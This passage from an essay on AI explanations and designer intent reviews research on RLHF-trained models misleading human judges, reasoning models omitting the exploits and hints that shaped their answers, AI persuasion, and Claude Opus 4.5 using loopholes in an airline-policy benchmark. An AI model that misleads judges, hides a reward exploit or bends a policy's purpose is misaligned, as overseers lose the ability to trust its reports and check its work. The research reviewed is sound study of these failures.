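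Newer systems argue much better than GPT-3 did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuasiveness depends heavily on the setting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21.

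A designer who asks a system to justify its solution invites open argument, the form with the larger effect. These two experiments show how far AI can move people, but giving to charity or changing one's mind about economic policy is not in itself a mistake. The studies with right and wrong answers are better evidence about whether AI moves people towards the truth.

### Training that rewards approval

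An explanation may be persuasive by chance. Training on approval makes it persuasive systematically, because it reinforces whatever people or their stand-ins accept. If a share p of a model's answers are right, and judges approve right answers at rate g and wrong ones at rate b, then

approval = p · g + (1 − p) · b.

With the opening figures of p = 0.5, g = 0.95 and b = 0.20, making another 10% of the answers right raises approval by 7.5 percentage points, while raising b by 10 points adds only 5. Once b has reached 0.80, making another 10% of the answers right adds only 1.5 points, while raising b by another 10 points still adds 5. So as the model gets better at defending wrong answers, training rewards it less for avoiding them.

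*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in two small language models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two alternative reward models, one learned from careful human ratings of arguments and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests like those people write to check a program.

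The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program. The readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
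|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful ratings | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, website preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The figures in the last column can be used in the opening calculation. Even if the readers had approved every correct answer, and half of all answers had been correct, the chance that an approved answer was right would have fallen from 71% to 61% with the model trained on careful ratings, and from 77% to 68% for the programs.

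The judges did not become careless, as the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540. Reinforcement learning itself did not cause the problem either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, correctness rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. The programs came without any argument, so only the reading results concern explanations in the usual sense. The programming results show that judges can also be misled when they rely on their own tests.

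The experiment was limited by its small models and short time limit, and most designers would spend more than ten minutes on a solution they meant to use. But Liang and colleagues later found a similar gap between approval and real benefit in their shopping assistants. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a "sneaky" prover, Wen and colleagues did not set out to train a model to deceive.

That may also make the problem harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a method that searches a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models here. A model can mislead people without planning to if training kept the answers they found convincing.

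Using an AI as the judge does not avoid this problem. In the reading task, the judge during training was a model, and one version had learned from ratings people made without a time limit. Training for a higher score from that version still produced wrong answers that were more convincing to humans, which suggests it had learned some human weaknesses along with human standards. In the consultancy experiments, persuasive speakers also misled model judges.

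### Stated reasons and the real causes of an answer

A designer who hears a system's reasons may assume that they led to the solution. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. For the multiple-choice questions in their experiments, Steyvers and colleagues first recorded the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, then asked the model in a separate step to explain that answer. An explanation obtained this way defends an answer already chosen and may not describe how the model reached it.

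Even reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, often leave out what changed their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six environments where a planted exploit earned the reward. The model learned to use the exploit on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. In those five, a designer who read the model's reasoning to check whether a high score was legitimate would nearly always have missed the exploit.

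Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One sign, described in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful (2025)*, is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. The paper finds reasoning models generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me (2026)*, which reviews this research, cites a study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful but tested only hints about what the user seemed to believe. It also cites work separating faithfulness from "monitorability". A model's reasoning may be accurate and still be a poor basis for supervision if it leaves out a key factor. How often this happens differs sharply between model families.

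Unfaithful reasons do not make a solution bad. Deep Blue's admirers supplied a false reason for its rook move, but the move was pointless for other reasons. A correct program remains correct even if the model that wrote it gives a muddled account of how it got there, and the designer can compare that account with the code, which is what will run. The danger is greater when the system will keep making decisions, as with the loan applications in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. If the reasons it gives for a decision did not produce that decision, approving of them gives the designer little idea of what the system will do in later cases.

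### When explanations improve decisions

None of this means that designers should refuse to listen to explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. They begin with an ideal decision maker who uses all the information she has. Let X be everything she can see about a case, Ŷ the AI's recommendation, and Z an explanation computed from the two. If R stands for the best average result she can achieve with a given set of information, then

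R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An ideal reasoner learns nothing from the explanation, because she could have worked out everything in it from X and Ŷ. Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal, as everyone does. A real engineer, for example, gains a great deal when somebody points to the line of code that ignores backdated corrections, even though she would have found it herself given unlimited time.

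On this account, explanations should help only when the decision depends on details of the case and the explanation draws attention to details that people would otherwise fail to use. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with this in mind, one on detecting fake hotel reviews and the other Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews.

People's unaided judgements of hotel reviews contained little information about which were fake, so an explanation could add a lot. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. With beers and books, people were already using nearly all the information that most of the explanations could offer, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have foreseen this by first testing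 people without explanations.

The hotel result supports the use of explanations, but perhaps less strongly than it appears to. The experiment also tested random highlights, which carried no information about the review. These raised accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points for the real highlights (7 to 13). Much of the gain may therefore have come from the presence of highlights, which could have made people more willing to follow an AI that was far more accurate than they were. If so, the same highlights would do harm when the AI was usually wrong. The content of the real highlights may explain the remaining 3 points, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

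Explanations can also help model judges. In another test, Guo and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-14B, standing in for a human auditor, decide whether a second model had trained on toxic comments. The explanations it received listed the internal features that mattered most to the second model. The judge's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but it rose by 4 points with five. The features contained much more usable information than the judge used.

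Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement on average. They disagree with Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the AI's recommendation. A statement of how often the AI is wrong doesn't verify any single recommendation, but it may lead people to rely more on their own knowledge. Both sides can accept that such a statement is useful only if it is true, which requires someone to have measured the error rate.

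The equation also assumes that the designer can see everything the explanation draws on. An AI system that has run a million simulations has information she lacks, and a report of its results could be very useful. But she would have to take the report on trust unless it came with data or code that a colleague could use to reproduce the results.

### Which explanations earn approval

An explanation justifies approval if it makes the designer more willing to accept good solutions without making her equally willing to accept bad ones. The explanations most likely to do this make the solution easier to check, as Fan Hui's diagram of AlphaGo's move 40 did for other strong players. An explanation also justifies approval when it gives the designer facts she lacked and can confirm, as when colleagues told Frénoy that overlapping genes exist in nature. An accurate warning that the solution may be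 wrong helps too, because it makes her less likely to approve a bad one.

An explanation can win a designer's approval through its length, its confident tone or a satisfying sense that everything fits. So can a valid argument whose premises she can't check, or an account of the system's reasoning that nobody has compared with its behaviour. None of these gives her a reason to prefer a good solution to a bad one. Good solutions may come with them too, so a designer who distrusted them on principle would reject some good solutions.

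The same explanation often contains some claims that a reader can check and others that they can't. In Kierulf's account of Move 37, for example, a reader can check the sequence of stones on the board, but not why AlphaGo chose the move.

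## Whether an explanation reveals what the designer wanted or changes it

Even if a designer has checked every claim in an explanation, it can be hard to tell why she approves of the solution. The explanation may have shown her that the solution does what she wanted all along, or it may have changed what she wants. To find out, someone has to know what she wanted at the start, and a case from November 2025 shows how unclear that can be.

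### A way round an airline's rule

The company Sierra makes τ²-bench, a test in which an AI system plays a customer service agent who talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a written company policy. In the airline part, the policy bans changes to basic economy bookings, and the scoring rules count a refusal of such requests as correct.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes found a way to help instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on testing the model, describes two methods. In one, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In the other, it used a rule that lets passengers change cabin, even from basic economy, if they keep their flights. The model upgraded the customer to a higher class, where the policy allows flight changes, and then changed the flights.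 It could also move the customer back down afterwards.

The benchmark scored this as a failure. In the system card, Anthropic called both methods loopholes and wrote that using them "conflicted with the apparent intent" of the policy. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, it called the cabin upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and praised it as creative problem solving. It added that in other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking.

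Anthropic also corrected the airline test and sent the corrections to the benchmark's makers. The system card gives these scores for three of its models:

| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

The 17.7-point rise does not show how often Opus 4.5 used the loopholes, because the corrections also covered other faults in the tasks and the grading. The older Opus 4.1 gained almost as much, although Anthropic describes the loopholes only in connection with Opus 4.5, so the other faults may account for much of the rise. A footnote in the card gives a slightly different original score for Opus 4.5, 67.9%.

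Anthropic then tried a clearer policy, stating that the aim was to prevent modifications by any path, including indirect ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic had attributed the model's use of them to empathy, because its written reasoning included remarks such as "This is heartbreaking" about a customer with a death in the family. Written reasoning is a doubtful guide to the causes of a model's behaviour, so the effect of the new wording is better evidence. It suggests that the model would have respected the purpose of the ban if the original policy had stated it.

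### Whose intent the upgrade revealed

The airline is fictional, so it had no reasons of its own for the ban that anyone could ask about. The best evidence of intent is the scoring rule, which shows that the test's designers wanted the agent to refuse. But Anthropic says in the announcement that the designers had not anticipated the upgrade. If so, they had decided how an agent should answer the request but had not formed a view of this solution.

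A real airline could have several reasons for such a ban. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $120 and an ordinary economy ticket, which allows changes, costs $180. If the airline wants travellers to pay for flexibility, a customer who upgrades for $60 and then changes flights has paid the proper price, so the solution is legitimate. If the customer then downgrades and gets the $60 back, they have changed flights without paying for flexibility, and the solution is an exploit. If the airline instead wants people with cheap tickets to stay on their flights, the upgrade is an exploit whether or not the customer gets the $60 back.

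The model's reasoning, which Anthropic printed in the announcement, did not address these purposes. The model went through the rules, noted that the upgrade would cost more, and concluded that this was "a legitimate path within the policy". That seems correct as an account of what the rules permitted, and according to the system card, the model did stay within their letter. An airline manager who read the reasoning would learn what the policy permitted, but would still have to decide what the policy was for.

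In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, sides with the model. He considers its behaviour acceptable unless the instructions tell it to obey the spirit of the rules, and says human agents have done the same for him in exactly this situation. He thinks an airline that dislikes the result should fix the rule. He reports that Opus 4.5 found the decision hard but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. These opinions show that the policy was ambiguous, but they can't reveal what its writers intended, because neither Mowshowitz nor the models wrote it.

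There is no sign that anyone's aims changed in this case. Anthropic published both descriptions with the same launch, and they mostly apply different standards. In the card, Anthropic compares the behaviour with the apparent purpose of the airline's policy, and in the announcement it compares the behaviour with what its customers say they like about the model. A solution can be a loophole by the first standard and welcome by the second. However, the word "legitimate" in the announcement suggests that the airline should have no complaint, and a company launching a product has a motive to say so. If an airline read the announcement and decided it liked the upgrade, it might have discovered what it already wanted, or Anthropic might have persuaded it to want something new.

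### What a fully informed designer would want

Some philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person in a way that allows her to be mistaken about it. Peter Railton's version, from 1986, is one of the best known. Let A be the actual person, and A⁺ the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning. Then, roughly,

x is good for A if and only if A⁺ would want A to want x.

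The definition is based on what A⁺ would want for A, because the two need different things. A fully informed engineer doesn't need a light that warns of an overheating brake, since she already knows when the brake will overheat, but she would want her uninformed self to have one. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes A⁺ as an "Ideal Advisor" who understands the options intellectually and imaginatively.

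These theories are about a person's well-being, but they are easy to adapt to a designer's intent. An explanation would then reveal what the designer wanted if it moved her verdict towards the one she would give if she were fully informed. *MONA* similarly defines reward hacking in terms of a better-informed judge.

It may be impossible to inform somebody fully without changing her. The philosopher David Sobel made this objection in a 1994 paper, which gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarises. To compare possible lives, the advisor may have to know what each is like from the inside, which she may only be able to learn by living it. If she lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones, she cannot learn what the later ones are like for someone without those memories. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge them differently at different stages, and Sobel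 sees no good way of choosing between the judgments.

A designer has a milder form of this problem. After working with an odd solution for six months, she knows it far better than she did at first, but she has also become used to it, and she could not have gained that knowledge without spending the time.

The order in which she learns things may matter too. Suppose she first reads complaints from customers who suffered under a strict rule, and then sees how much money a loophole would cost. She may decide the money is worth spending to treat customers decently. If she sees the costs first, she may think the customers are trying to get something for nothing. She ends up fully informed either way, but her judgment may differ, and the theory gives no obvious reason to prefer one judgment over the other.

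According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that what our fully informed selves would judge need not have authority over us. She argues that the theory identifies a person with their current motives, but their ideals of what kind of person to be may conflict with those motives. Rosati also worries about the changes a person would have to undergo to become fully informed. Beaulieu replies that ideals are part of a person's motives, so the theory can take them into account.

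Gwern's summary cites two replies to Sobel. Stephen Campbell thinks a rough ranking of lives is good enough, since people can't precisely rank ice cream flavours either. Anton Tupa argues that an advisor can judge a life from facts about it without living it. Fumagalli (2025) still defends such theories in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Campbell's answer seems adequate for most engineering decisions, since a designer choosing between two braking systems rarely needs to know what it is like to be someone else. But it is weaker when an explanation concerns what the system should be for, because the order in which she hears the facts may then change her conclusion.

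David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on gwern's summary, asks why anyone should idealise the judge. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check. The same distinction applies to approval, which could be evidence that a solution is acceptable or could be what makes it acceptable. If the designer had a definite aim before the explanation, better information should help her judge whether the solution serves it. If she had no definite aim, her informed verdict partly creates one. She may still have good reasons to want to be informed first, but she can't justify the verdict by saying it revealed her aim.

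### Why being glad later is not enough

A designer might defend accepting the solution by saying she is glad she did. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines this kind of argument about decisions not yet made in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). She describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She expected to be glad the next day if she worked, so she concluded that she should work, which seems sensible.

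Suppose a girl of 14 is considering having a child. She can predict that she would love the child and be glad to have had it. It does not follow that she should have a child at 14, when waiting would make her life go much better. Harman considers the mother's later gladness entirely reasonable because she would love her child. But the girl does not yet love that child, so she does not yet have that reason to prefer having it.

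Harman uses the case to reject what she calls Reflection for Desires, the principle that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse at judging by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because a belief is supposed to be true and the truth about a given question stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, since it depends partly on whom and what a person has come to love.

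The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties. If later gladness showed that a choice was right, both choices would be right. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't show which is right. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and can barely make ends meet, and a fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be gladder to have had the fifth child than to have decided against it, because love is stronger than satisfaction with one's own prudence.

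Harman still counts later gladness as evidence that a choice was right, though other facts can defeat that evidence. For example, she would be glad to have worked on the paper because that was the better choice. The evidence fails if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from attachment. It also fails if the person can no longer identify with who she would have been had she chosen differently.

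Attachment is the most relevant of these for a designer who has used a solution for some time. Suppose a chief engineer adopts an AI system's unusual design, and her company hires people to maintain it and builds two products on it. A year later she is glad of the decision. She may be right to be glad, because replacing the design would now put colleagues out of work. But that reason did not exist when she made the decision, so her gladness is poor evidence that the design was the better choice at the time. Later analysis of Move 37, by contrast, showed that the move was already sound when AlphaGo played it.

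Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, extends Harman's question to decisions that one person makes for another and that may shape who the other person becomes. Howard argues that "you'll be glad I did it" has limits as a justification for such decisions, though it is a tempting one. An AI system that acts for a designer and then explains itself may be relying on the same justification.

### Initial, current and final preferences

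Carroll and colleagues put the problem into mathematical form. They describe a person at each step t by a "cognitive state" θₜ, which includes everything that affects her ratings, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's action aₜ can change both the state of the world, sₜ, and the person's cognitive state. Designers who want to add up her ratings over H steps must therefore decide whose ratings to use:

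initial: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀),

current: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ),

final: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H),

with t running from 0 to H − 1. If one course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous".

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. A designer asks an AI system to make a city's buses faster. This is difficult, so the system proposes to spend the money on screens that show when the next bus will arrive. It argues that passengers mind uncertainty more than delay. At first the designer would rate each month of work on faster buses at 3 and each month of screens at −2. If the system starts on the screens and keeps making its case, she comes round after a month and rates each later month of screens at 6. Over four months the totals are:

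| Preferences used | Faster buses | Screens, with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × (−2) = −8 |
| Current | 4 × 3 = 12 | −2 + 3 × 6 = 16 |
| Final | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 6 = 24 |

If her current preferences count, persuading her is worthwhile from the third month, when the screens have scored a total of 10 and faster buses would have scored 9. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because users click according to what they want at the time. If her final preferences count, persuading her scores higher even over a single month, by 6 to 3. Standard training on human feedback is closer to this second objective, since people rate an answer after reading all of it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may be why such training can produce flattery and overconfident answers.

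Counting only the designer's initial preferences prevents the swap in this example, but the same rule can keep a person from changing for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie initially approved of unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot would encourage them even if he was likely to question them later.

Relying on a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant can motivate him, but if it does, he will find that he dislikes the life, stop wanting it, and rate each further step at −10. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, and he will be unhappy throughout.

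A different version of the bus example favours the screens. Suppose the designer always wanted contented passengers and assumed that speed was the way to please them. A good survey then shows that not knowing when the bus will come bothers them more. Her ratings and the totals in the table change exactly as before, but now the explanation has revealed how to get what she wanted. In the original story, she may have wanted people to get home sooner, and the system talked her out of it. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a new story about their own examples can make the influence look desirable without changing any of the mathematics.

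The totals cannot show whether an explanation revealed what the designer wanted or changed it, because θ includes beliefs as well as preferences. θ changes both when a designer learns a fact and when a designer gives up a goal, so telling these cases apart requires looking at what caused the change.

A full-information theory would use the ratings from one cognitive state, the ideal advisor's, throughout. Carroll and colleagues call this "privileged reward" and see nothing wrong with it if somebody can identify the right state. Choosing that state requires a value judgement, and the system may still move the person away from it, as it did with Derek.

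They also propose a more cautious rule, which permits a policy π only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(nothing; θ) for every θ.

In the bus example, suppose doing nothing is always worth 0. The initial designer rates the screens at −8, so the rule forbids them. The rule allows faster buses if the persuaded designer would still rate them at, say, 1 a month. If she would rate them at −1 because she now saw them as a waste of money, the rule forbids them too, and the system may do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often be too restrictive. It would also forbid the screens in the story where the survey was right, so it protects against manipulation but blocks some real discoveries.

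### Signs that separate the two cases

A designer can look for signs of what changed her mind. None is conclusive, but several are easy to check.

One test is whether the designer would have accepted the same fact from a neutral source. Frénoy could have learned about overlapping genes from a textbook as easily as from his colleagues. Alice's assistant soothed her into being content to eat badly, which a doctor's plain account of her diet would hardly have done. In the bus case, a colleague could give the designer the survey results in a table, without the system's argument. If the table alone changes her mind, she has probably learned something about how to please passengers. If she needs the system's moving account of an anxious commuter, her aims may have shifted. But some facts are hard to grasp without an explanation, so failing this test is a reason to investigate further, not proof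 of manipulation.

She can also test whether her approval survives a rival explanation. Suppose 40 transport planners each hear the case for the screens and an equally well-argued case for faster buses, with half hearing the screens case first and half hearing it last. If 15 approve the screens in one group and 14 in the other, the order hardly matters. If 7 approve when they hear the screens case first and 16 when they hear it last, approval depends considerably on which case came last. The planners should not already be committed to the screens, because someone already convinced can resist every rival argument. Bob's belief in conspiracy theories would probably survive many good replies, but that would not show that he had wanted to hold it all along.

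A record of the original aim makes the comparison easier. If the designer wrote "passengers should get home sooner" before the project began, she can ask how the screens serve that aim. If the answer is "people who know the bus is late can walk", she can test whether that is true. But if she accepts an answer such as "getting home sooner was never that important", she is abandoning the aim. She may have good reasons to do so, but she should then approve the screens as a new project rather than as a success at the old one.

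Based on Harman's argument, we could ask the designer what she would advise someone who has yet to choose. The mother who had a child at 14 can be glad of her child and still advise another girl to wait. Similarly, the chief engineer can be glad of the design her company has built on and still advise another company with the same original needs to choose differently. If she would, her gladness probably comes from attachment. If she would recommend the design to them as well, the design more likely served those needs.

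Where the original aim was vague, as in the airline's policy, the designer can list the possible purposes and choose one before she learns which one would allow the solution. An airline could choose between banning flight changes by any means and making customers pay for flexibility. Upgrading to change flights is an exploit under the ban but legitimate under the payment rule, although moving the customer back down for a refund is not legitimate under either.
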